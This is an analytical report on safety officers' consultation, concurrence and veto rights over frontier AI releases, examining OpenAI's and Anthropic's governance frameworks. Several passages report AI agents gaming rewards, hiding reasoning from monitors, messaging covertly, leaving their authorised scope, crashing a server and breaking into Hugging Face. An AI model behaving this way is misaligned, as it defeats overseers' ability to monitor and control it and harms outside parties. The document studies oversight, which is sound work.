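# Consultation and concurrence rights for safety officers in frontier AI release decisions

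## The release decision and the forms a safety officer's say can take

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and each company mostly decides for itself when a new model is safe enough to offer to the public. The release decision is the choice to make a model available outside the company. A safety officer is a person or standing group inside the company whose job is to judge whether the model is safe to release.

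Companies differ in how much weight they give the officer's judgement. Under a consultation right, the decision-maker must inform and hear the officer before deciding, but may go against the advice. Under a concurrence right, the release cannot proceed until the officer explicitly agrees. OpenAI has an advisory group below a board committee that can halt a release, while at Anthropic an officer decides jointly with the chief executive.

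A company can also use a model without releasing it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) separates research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff) and external deployment, with different protections at each stage. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its staff made heavy use of an unreleased system, "Model 2", for coding, generating data and carrying out multi-step tasks. It had no current plan to release the system, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

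### The steps of a release decision

Most large developers have a safety framework, a published policy on how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks. The details vary considerably, but release decisions tend to follow the same steps.

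Capability tests come first, and in them testers try to find out the worst the model could do, such as help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer systems, or carry out AI research with little human help. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a risk becomes severe and the model needs new protections. For instance, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology if it could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training create a known biological threat.

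Whether a model crosses a risk threshold can stay unclear for weeks. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of a model named Astra because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. After more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that the model met its Critical threshold and so needed stronger safeguards. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. A safety officer can have a say as early as this testing stage, by choosing the tests or ruling on whether a result meets the threshold.

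The next step is to test the safeguards, which include filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who gets access, and security against theft of the model itself. Testers attack them and record what gets through. An officer can set how hard the testers must try, which matters because almost any filter will look good after a week of half-hearted attacks.

Someone then writes up the results. The most demanding format is a safety case, which OpenAI describes in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) as a "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based" argument about risk. OpenAI was discussing training runs, and it treats the safety case as an aspiration, conceding that the method will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The safety officer may write the assessment or only review one written by the product team. A reviewer is in a weaker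 position because the writer has already chosen which results to lead with.

The assessment ends in a recommendation to release, release with conditions, or wait. Someone senior must then decide whether to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards. This is a judgement, because no test brings that risk to zero. Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR compared contain conditions for halting a deployment, but a person still has to apply them. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before a High-capability model is released, and someone has to decide what is sufficient. Most of the argument about safety officers' rights concerns the decision to accept residual risk. Launch follows, sometimes to a few customers first, and many frameworks provide for further tests afterwards.

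### Five rights and one invented release

Suppose a developer called Larkfield plans to launch a model on the 15th of the month. Capability tests show that the model could help a biology undergraduate make a known pathogen, so Larkfield adds a filter. On the 9th, testers find that requests in one rarely used language get past it. Engineers patch the filter on the 11th. Rerunning the full set of attacks will take until the 21st. The safety officer wants to wait for the result. The chief executive thinks the patch is fine, and a competitor launches on the 16th.

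Under a right to notice, Larkfield only has to tell the officer about the launch date and the patch. Nobody has to wait for her reply, though she will probably give one anyway. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012), a study of how American law makes one government agency listen to another, points out that officials talk informally all the time, whatever the statutes require. Any formal right should be compared with that informal contact, but the paper notes that such contact can lapse and that outsiders can hardly see or evaluate it.

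A consultation right obliges the chief executive to hear the officer before he decides. He hears her on the 12th, disagrees, and launches on the 15th. The outcome is the same as under notice, but he has launched knowing that the re-test is unfinished, and he cannot later claim otherwise. The right does little if the meeting takes place on the evening of the 14th, or if she has not seen the test results. She has no right to be consulted if the policy provides only that he "may" consult her. American pesticide law contains a clause of that kind, and Freeman and Rossi doubt that it produces much consultation that would not have happened anyway.

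A duty to give reasons adds a record, because whenever the chief executive goes against the advice, he must write down why. At Larkfield he would have to explain in writing why an untested patch is good enough for a model that can help make a pathogen. He may have a good reason, perhaps that the flaw was narrow and the engineers understand it fully. He may also find that he can't justify the release, and wait. The board can later read any reasons he gives, and a court might too.

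The same pesticide law includes an example of this duty. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must ask the Secretary of Agriculture for an opinion on its draft regulations. If the Secretary comments in writing within thirty days, the EPA must publish the comments with its response. Freeman and Rossi also describe a stricter version, in which the agency must follow the advice by default. The federal agency that licenses hydropower dams may reject certain recommendations from other agencies only when it believes that following them would conflict with its legal duties, and it must publish findings to support that belief. A Larkfield policy on this model would let the chief executive overrule the officer only on a short list of grounds, which presumably would not include a competitor's launch on the 16th.

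Under a concurrence right, the launch needs the officer's agreement. She withholds it until the re-test results are in, so the launch does not happen on the 15th. Her formal, recorded refusal is called a non-concurrence. Some organisations also record non-concurrences from people whose agreement is not required, and those do not block the decision. The American government has binding concurrence rights too. For example, the Secretary of the Interior cannot issue regulations on the disposal of coal mining waste until the EPA concurs.

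A veto is the power to stop the decision by objecting. Larkfield tells the officer that the launch will go ahead unless she objects by the end of the 14th, and she stops it by objecting.

How much power a consultation right gives in practice depends partly on the legal consequences of ignoring the advice. Federal agencies must consult wildlife officials about major actions that might jeopardise protected species, but they formally keep considerable discretion over how to respond. Freeman and Rossi observe that the duty can still work as a veto, because an agency that disregards the advice risks penalties and defeat in court. A company's internal policy has no such backing unless a law or contract supplies it, so an officer at Larkfield with only a consultation right should not expect the same deference.

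### Silence, delay and finality

Freeman and Rossi treat concurrence requirements as conferring veto power. The two rights have the same effect when the safety officer states her position, but if she says nothing, only a concurrence requirement stops the release.

| Right | Officer asks to wait, chief executive disagrees | Officer stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Launch on the 15th | Launch on the 15th |
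| Consultation | Launch on the 15th | Launch on the 15th, if she had a proper chance to speak |
| Consultation with a duty to give reasons | Launch on the 15th, with written reasons | Launch on the 15th, no reasons due |
| Concurrence | No launch until she agrees | No launch |
| Veto | No launch | Launch on the 15th |

On these definitions, a veto is in one respect weaker than concurrence, although it sounds like the strongest of the five rights. A veto holder has to object to block a release, while a concurrence holder can also block it by doing nothing. If the officer does not respond because they are ill that week, have four other models to review, or have received the file without the page about the patch, the model ships under a veto but waits under a concurrence right.

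The difference also changes how people behave beforehand. A product team that needs the officer's signature has good reason to send her the results early and answer her questions, while a team that needs only her silence benefits from a late or thin file. It is also socially harder for her to stop a launch that a few hundred colleagues expect than to say she has not finished reading.

Requiring concurrence can stall a release for reasons unrelated to safety, such as when the officer's post is vacant or she uses delay to bargain over something else. A company can name a deputy to cover absences. It can also set a deadline after which silence counts as agreement, but the officer must then object in time to stop the release, so she has a veto even if the policy still calls it concurrence. Readers of a safety framework should check whether it sets such a deadline.

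Vetoes differ in how long they last. A delaying veto blocks a decision for a fixed time, or until someone with authority decides again. A final veto lasts until the officer withdraws it, and nobody in the company can override it. If Larkfield's officer can delay a launch by seven days, her objection moves it from the 15th to the 22nd, one day after the re-test ends, which is all she wanted. If the re-test took two months, a seven-day delay would help her very little. So a delaying veto suits disputes that more evidence will soon settle. If the officer and the chief executive have the same evidence but disagree about how much risk to accept, a delaying veto only postpones the launch.

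### Escalation

Escalation means taking a disagreement to a higher body, usually the board. It can accompany any of the five rights. Even an officer who has only a right to notice can write to the board when she hears of a launch, and the chief executive then has to answer to the people who can dismiss him.

Whether escalation to the board works depends on two details. The first is whether the launch pauses while the board considers the matter. A pause gives the officer a temporary veto, but without one the board may be discussing a model that customers already have. The second is whether the officer can reach the board directly or must go through the chief executive, the person she is complaining about.

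If the chief executive can also escalate, by asking the board to release the model after the officer withholds her concurrence, the officer's right is only as strong as the board's willingness to back her.

### The three lines model

Many industries divide this kind of work according to the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors promotes. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) applies the model to organisations that provide AI. The first line is the department that develops and operates the system. The second is the risk management department, which checks the first. The third is internal audit, which independently verifies the work of both.

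*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) distinguishes the chief risk officer, who reports on the level of risk, from the chief audit executive, who tells the board how far to trust those reports. A safety officer belongs in the second line. In an AI company that position can blur, because the people who understand a safeguard well enough to judge it often built it. Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) raises the related concern that it is not always clear who in an AI company is responsible for managing risk, and offers the model as a way to assign the roles and close gaps between them.

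### Why the question is live

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted whether their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, people inside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to continue training new ones at all. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

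They had two technical worries. The first was that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for passing tests, can teach a capable model to game the reward, and to get around safety restrictions if that raises its score. The second was that some advanced internal models concealed their reasoning or gave misleading explanations that satisfied the people monitoring them. If that is right, it matters for the release decision, because capability and safeguard tests are only as good as the testers' ability to see what the model is doing. The less the tests can establish, the more the decision depends on someone's judgement of the residual risk.

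Some staff did not trust the people who make that judgement. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are...* reports that several employees worried executives would choose profit over safety and had become "out of touch" with the severity of the risks. California made a similar charge when it sued OpenAI that month. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general alleged that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He cited about 80 incidents of "loss of control", including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

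This is thin evidence about what the companies' safety officers think. The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people are a small part of two large companies. Someone "familiar with internal discussions" may not work on safety. A lawsuit's allegations give only one side's case, and, as IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too...* notes, Axios did not include any executive's response to the specific charge about profits.

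The companies did not dismiss the concern, though. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back releases even at a commercial cost. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. These replies describe what the companies intend to do, but not who inside them could insist on it if the chief executive changed his mind.

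Anthropic's spokesperson also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which points to a limit of every right described above. A company that keeps its strongest model for its own staff makes no release decision about it, so an officer who has a say only over releases has none over that model, however long the staff use it.

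## OpenAI: an advisory group below a board committee that can halt a release

OpenAI gives two bodies a formal say over the safety of a release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews each frontier model and recommends what to do with it. Its members are close to the evidence but cannot stop a launch, because the decision belongs to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates. The Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors of the nonprofit that controls the company, can halt a release, but its members are part-time and depend heavily on the company for what they know about a model.

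### From test results to a recommendation

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) sets out the advisory group's tasks. It covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. It addresses only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

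Each ability has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI may release it only with safeguards that sufficiently minimise that risk. A model at the Critical threshold could create a new kind of threat, and it needs safeguards even during development.

The group has a say before anyone tests a model. It approves the threat models, which describe how an AI system could lead to severe harm and from which OpenAI derives the thresholds. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group decides, and a model outside the framework goes through none of the later steps. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and also agents that only its own staff use if they are a substantial advance, so the group has a role in some internal deployments too.

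For each covered model, staff run a set of automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The group may then conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive" to gather slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. OpenAI sets pass marks for the automated tests in advance, but the group does not have to follow them mechanically. It judges all the evidence, including how good the tests were.

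If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well they work, and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stricter conditions. OpenAI asks the group to keep its proposals as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which encourages it to propose conditions rather than a plain refusal. The group may seek independent expert opinion on the evidence, but does not have to.

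At Larkfield, the invented company with the untested patch, an advisory group like this would probably recommend running the full re-test and waiting for the result on the 21st. The chief executive could reject that recommendation and launch on the 15th.

### What the framework leaves to the chief executive

An appendix to the framework gives all final decisions to "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive or a person he designates. These decisions include whether to accept residual risk and whether to launch. Leadership can approve or reject the advisory group's recommendations.

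Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs to make. OpenAI wants the membership to combine continuity with fresh perspectives, and expects the chair to rotate. Those aims are sensible, but the short terms also allow a chief executive who finds an adviser difficult to let her term run out instead of dismissing her.

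These provisions would amount to a consultation right, but one sentence puts even that in doubt. OpenAI writes that leadership "can also make decisions without the SAG's participation" (the SAG is the advisory group), and explains that the group cannot "filibuster". This could mean only that the group can't hold up a launch by failing to answer, or it could mean that the chief executive may leave the group out altogether. The word "filibuster" favours the narrower reading, but the permission comes with no conditions. The group does not first have to miss a deadline, and nobody has to record that leadership went ahead without it. A chief executive could therefore rely on the sentence to skip the group for any release, however dangerous the model.

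Under the framework, OpenAI undertakes to document the relevant reports that go to the group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. For major launches, OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning for the decision to deploy. These commitments don't quite amount to a duty to give reasons for going against advice. The advisers must explain their reasoning internally, but the chief executive need not write down why he overruled them, and he could publish an explanation of a launch without mentioning that his advisers wanted to wait.

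The framework's firmest promise, that no High model will be released without sufficient safeguards, depends on the same discretion. OpenAI makes the advisory group responsible for assessing whether the safeguards are sufficient. If the group finds that they aren't and the chief executive disagrees, the better reading of the text is that he can still release the model, since the group only recommends, he makes all final decisions, and the framework expressly lets him accept residual risk. One could still argue that the group's finding settles the matter and that a launch would break the promise.

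A competitor's launch can also count in favour of release. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. This announcement is the closest the framework comes to requiring the chief executive to explain a decision to relax a standard.

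An adviser whom leadership overrules has no direct way to take her objection to the board. The group's recommendations go to leadership. The Safety and Security Committee gets "visibility into processes", may review decisions, and may require reports from leadership, so the account it receives comes from the people who made the decision. The board can reverse a decision, but the framework does not require OpenAI to delay a launch while directors consider it. Any employee may report a suspected violation of the framework through a separate policy on raising concerns, but overruling the advisory group is not a violation, so that policy would not obviously help her.

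### The 2023 version and the 2026 legal document

OpenAI published the first version of the framework, a beta, in December 2023. This version created the advisory group and a dedicated Preparedness team, and limited deployment and development by level of risk, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies. The limit on release was simpler than the present one. OpenAI had said that it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk, Fortune (2025) reported when the second version came out.

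In the 2025 version, OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, which it said had played no operational part in its work, and relied on the test of sufficient safeguards. It also stopped re-running the capability tests on a model with its safeguards switched on, a method it called flawed, and now assesses each safeguard separately. That may well be better engineering, but a rule against releasing anything above "medium" leaves a chief executive less discretion than a test of whether safeguards are sufficient.

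In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under AI laws in California and the European Union. It applies to less extreme harm, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. If the residual risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until added safeguards have reduced the risk enough. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved". OpenAI does not name the approver in that sentence, and it refers readers to the appendix on leadership's powers for more detail on deployment decisions.

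This document is better on reasons because it requires OpenAI to write a justification for accepting the risk, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold. It is vaguer about the advisers' role. Their recommendations and those of outside experts inform the justification "as available and appropriate". It is unclear whether that qualification applies only to the outside experts or also to the advisory group.

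Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and campaigners from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, calls the newer document a watered-down version of the older one. Among other things, it objects that the older document makes the advisory group responsible for determining threat models, threshold crossings and whether safeguards are sufficient, while the newer one omits this. These are the group's most definite responsibilities, but the document that contains them has less legal force, because OpenAI faces penalties under California's SB 53 if it violates the newer one.

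When OpenAI published the newer document, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for how it manages the most serious risks, and that the newer document applies the relevant parts to specific legal obligations. This is a fair account of what the two documents are for, but it does not answer the complaint about enforcement. OpenAI can revise the framework by its own procedure, so the framework protects the advisory group only as long as the company wants it to.

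### The committee's power to halt a release

OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until the company resolved safety concerns (OpenAI, 2025). At that point, the committee's power came from OpenAI itself.

The committee's power to halt a release gained outside backing in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. Its business, a company controlled by a nonprofit, became a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit kept the sole power to appoint the corporation's directors and the power to remove them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions, which they recorded in a memorandum of understanding and a statement of no objection. Not For Private Gain reviews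 these concessions point by point. It is not neutral, since it regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public, but it credits OpenAI where it thinks the company has complied.

Under the agreements, the committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. It oversees the corporation's safety and security practices in developing and deploying models, and it may require measures to reduce risk, including halting a release. When the corporation's directors deal with safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not the financial interests of stockholders. A director who voted to release an unsafe model because a competitor was about to win customers would be breaking that rule, though proving it would require evidence of the director's motive.

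The agreements also provide for a contractual right of approval over the corporation's actions on safety and security. If this is a concurrence right, a model the committee hasn't considered can't be released, whereas if it is only a veto, the model can be. OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the nonprofit board's written consent defining the committee's authority, so outsiders can't tell which applies to a given release. It also hasn't explained what counts as a "safety and security" matter. A new frontier model presumably does. A decision to resume training after an incident should too, but only the contract could settle that.

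The Preparedness Framework predates the restructuring, so it refers to one OpenAI board where there are now two. It also describes the committee as reviewing decisions without mentioning its power to require a halt, so an employee who read only the framework would underestimate the committee's authority.

### Who sits above the company, and who could enforce the agreements

Zico Kolter chairs the committee. Under the agreements, he may sit only on the nonprofit's board but has full rights to observe the corporation's board meetings. This is meant to ensure that at least one person at those meetings has no obligations to the corporation. In September 2026 he was the only such person, because every other director of the nonprofit sat on both boards.

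OpenAI had until late October 2026 to designate a second director who would serve only the nonprofit. By September it had not done so, and the two directors it had since appointed, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards. Not For Private Gain points out that both men run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. They may still judge risk well, but customers usually want new models to be released.

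The attorneys general are the most obvious enforcers, because OpenAI made its commitments to them. They meet regularly with its leadership, and the agreements entitle them to retain experts at the nonprofit's expense. The nonprofit could presumably enforce the committee's approval right too, because that right is contractual, and it could remove directors of the corporation who ignored it. But nearly all of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the corporation's board, so they would have to act against a company they help oversee. Nothing OpenAI has published gives members of the advisory group, or any other employee, a way to enforce the agreements.

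California sued OpenAI in November 2026. It is unclear whether the state's case relies on the 2025 agreement. If it does, a court may have to decide what the committee's power covers, and outsiders would learn more from that ruling than they have since the restructuring.

OpenAI also plans to offer its shares to the public, reportedly in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will survive the offering.

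### How the committee has used its power

The best evidence that the committee has any effect is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, he said, it had asked for information or more data before its final review, which had also delayed a model. According to Kolter, nobody had pushed back.

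This is sworn evidence from the person best placed to know, and it suggests that the committee has real power. The reference to a "final review" also implies that, at least in those cases, the company waited for the committee before launching. If that is the normal practice, the committee has something close to a concurrence right, regardless of the contract's terms. Delays caused by requests for more data may be more important than those caused by objections, because a request is much easier to make and delays the launch just the same.

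Kolter "requested" delays and the company agreed, so nobody has seen what would happen if it refused. The excerpts of his testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes do not identify the models, the reasons for the delays or their length, so the delays could have been anything from a two-day wait for a missing table to a two-month wait for a new safeguard.

Events in the summer of 2026 raised the harder question of whether the committee hears about problems in time. In May, OpenAI staff noticed that agents that should have been isolated from one another were exchanging messages on an improvised board. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that it did not need to be stopped. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched the server and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face followed. OpenAI's decisions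 during these events concerned safety and security but not a release. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier failures. Since the attack, OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident.

Part-time directors need staff to follow events of this kind. The agreements require the corporation to provide the nonprofit with people and resources, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the corporation. In September it also had no chief executive. When a lawyer at the Musk trial asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he replied that the corporation "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the nonprofit makes grants. He was asked about research, so his answer is not necessarily a full account of the committee,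 but it oddly omits that the nonprofit is supposed to check whether the corporation has ensured safety.

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro reports that they will get access to some of the internal resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, such as unfinished models, source code and monitoring systems. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The evaluators' findings could give the directors information about the company that does not come through the chief executive. As ITPro describes the arrangement, the evaluators can examine and report on OpenAI's work but have no say over whether a model is released.

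### GPT-6 Astra and the promised rewrite

GPT-6 Astra tested the least developed part of the framework, its treatment of Critical models. In April 2025 OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards such a model would need, so it made a rule to halt further development until it had specified them. It also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

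In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. It paused work on the model and announced on 18 August that it would rewrite the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company thought the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building.

OpenAI announced mostly technical changes that day. Automated monitors would sample every token, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, and aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This adds roughly 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI made the monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. It had already been monitoring Astra's tool use this way since 7 August. The monitors had not been running on the model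 that broke into Hugging Face. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what that model could do.

OpenAI also slowed down. It wrote that it had paused some use of its frontier models in its research clusters immediately after the Hugging Face incident. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI meant to deploy, and said that the company's largest planned run was still on hold. These pauses were voluntary and expensive, which is some evidence against the view that the framework has no effect.

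OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August. On 1 September it designated Astra Critical, and two days later it began the rollout, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It had still not updated the framework. Not For Private Gain argues that the company was improvising safeguards at the moment it needed them, although the framework had promised standards in advance.

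In partial defence, OpenAI can claim that it specified the safeguards for critical capabilities before the release, as its rule required, because its September post on Astra has a section on them. But a blog post doesn't go through the process for amending the framework, in which the advisory group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation before leadership decides. If OpenAI can set the standard for its most dangerous models in a launch announcement, the people who want to launch have considerable influence over that standard.

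The release went ahead, so the committee evidently did not halt it. The directors may have examined the safeguards closely and been satisfied with them.

OpenAI does not seem to have published the rewritten framework yet. The newest items on its *Safety* news page in early November were a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, a cybersecurity model and an update on violence prevention. Until the new text is out, the April 2025 version and its appendix on leadership's powers appear to remain in force. Constantin's account of the August announcement does not suggest that OpenAI intends to change who decides.

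### GPT-6.1 Astra and the words "may be reviewed"

OpenAI was more cautious with its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned a public release in October 2026. In late September it shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

This is the outcome a safety officer would hope for, and it is good evidence that internal tests can stop a launch at OpenAI. It is very weak evidence about anyone's right to stop one, because the reports attribute the decision to OpenAI as a company. They don't show whether Altman followed the advisory group's recommendation, decided before it made one, or gave way to the committee. If he held the model back on his own judgement, he could release the next one the same way.

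In November, OpenAI described how it manages risk from training to deployment, including a safety review between stages. The company wrote that determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. On its face, this wording gives the group no right to be consulted. It makes review optional and doesn't specify who decides. If whoever makes the determination also decides whether to consult the group, the group hears about the cases that person already considers doubtful. The "may" clause in American pesticide law that Freeman and Rossi criticised has the same weakness.

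On a more generous reading, "may" refers to minor safety determinations, and the major ones still go to the group as before. The post describes how the company works and does not amend the framework, under which the group reviews the relevant reports for every covered deployment. A large developer also makes many minor determinations, and reviewing them all would waste the group's time.

That would be a reasonable practice, but the post cannot make it a right. An adviser who complained that leadership had left her out of a decision would have to rely on the framework, and leadership could cite the sentence about filibusters. OpenAI could settle the question in the rewrite by writing that determinations above a stated level of risk "must" go to the group before release.

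### The people who prepare the evidence

The advisory group and the committee both rely on staff to run the evaluations and write the reports. In 2026, two disputes arose over how OpenAI treats those staff.

The first concerned the Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Senior staff in existing teams took over its responsibilities, with biological and cyber risks assigned to different people. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report and added that nobody appeared to have lost their job.

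An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin added the denial to her article and conceded that she should have asked for comment first. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

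Both sides describe specialists who each handle one kind of risk, but they disagree about whether those specialists still make up a team. Constantin worried that no single team now had an overall view of the risks, and OpenAI answers that Jain has one. The practical question for the advisory group is whether someone still combines the separate findings before they reach it. A model that is slightly worrying in both cybersecurity and its ability to act alone may be very worrying overall, and two specialists reporting separately could miss that.

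The framework does not protect the team in either case. It makes the advisory group responsible for overseeing the work "in partnership with the safety organization leader", so OpenAI can reorganise everyone below that leader without amending the framework.

The second dispute was over OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers at the start of October: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Wang had co-led the company's work on safety cases. Korbak said a manager told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

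The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited a "significant breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. Balesni thought the company was implying that he had leaked its intellectual property, and he denied doing so. Outsiders can't judge between these accounts. A company is entitled to dismiss people who leak its secrets and often can't discuss the details in public, but an employer with a bad motive would probably give the same explanation.

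Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their response, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, among others. They argue that colleagues have become afraid to speak, and that the freedom to raise concerns and work with outside experts is itself a safety mechanism. Their argument does not depend on why OpenAI fired them. A researcher who finds a flaw in a safeguard may understate it or leave it out if she thinks reporting it could get her fired. The advisory group would then recommend release in good faith, and the committee would have no reason to object.

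## Anthropic: an officer who decides jointly with the chief executive

At OpenAI, an advisory group makes a recommendation and the chief executive decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, shares the decision with a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member responsible for implementing the company's safety framework. Under that framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the two "make the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any deployment or development plans that follow from it.

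Deciding jointly with the chief executive formally puts the officer in a far stronger position than OpenAI's advisers. But the policy has no rule for what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree, and since February 2026 it has left much more of the safety standard to their judgement.

Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026. It was the fourth revision since the start of April, so anyone relying on the exact wording should check the current version, which Anthropic has committed to keeping on its website.

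### From a risk report to a decision

The joint decision is one step in the procedure for Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report covers the threats Anthropic considers, what its models can do, how well its safeguards work, and the risk that remains. Anthropic must also say whether it believes the benefits justify that risk, and why.

Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the feedback go to the chief executive and the officer for "final review and approval". Once they have approved the report, they must promptly send it, with their decisions and the internal feedback, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the directors. The directors therefore see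 the staff's criticisms, but only after the chief executive and the officer have decided.

### Why this reads as a concurrence right

The policy requires active approval from both the chief executive and the officer (the RSO). It sets no deadline after which the officer's silence counts as agreement, and it has no clause letting the chief executive proceed alone. The officer's listed duties include "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions". For some reports, the policy also requires approval from the board and the Trust, "rather than just the CEO and RSO", which implies that an ordinary report needs approval from both the CEO and the RSO.

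The better reading is that without agreement there is no determination, so the plan waits. But Anthropic never states that each needs the other's agreement to act, so the chief executive could claim that he keeps the final decision unless the policy expressly takes it away. The officer's job includes "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", which would presumably cover this question. That gives her a strong argument, provided the chief executive accepts her ruling on the extent of her own power.

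The board might not hear about such a deadlock. The duty to inform directors starts when the chief executive and the officer approve a report, so a refusal does not trigger it. The officer could write to a director, but the policy gives her no formal way to escalate and does not require anyone to record that she did not concur.

The timing of the reports creates a bigger gap. Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every release. If it releases a model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis only when the model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The approval procedure is written for Risk Reports, and the policy does not expressly extend it to these separate analyses. For a release between reports, the officer would have to rely on her general duty to approve "relevant" decisions, a word the policy does not define.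 She could probably establish that the release is relevant, since she interprets the policy, but a rule that every frontier release needs her signature would make that unnecessary.

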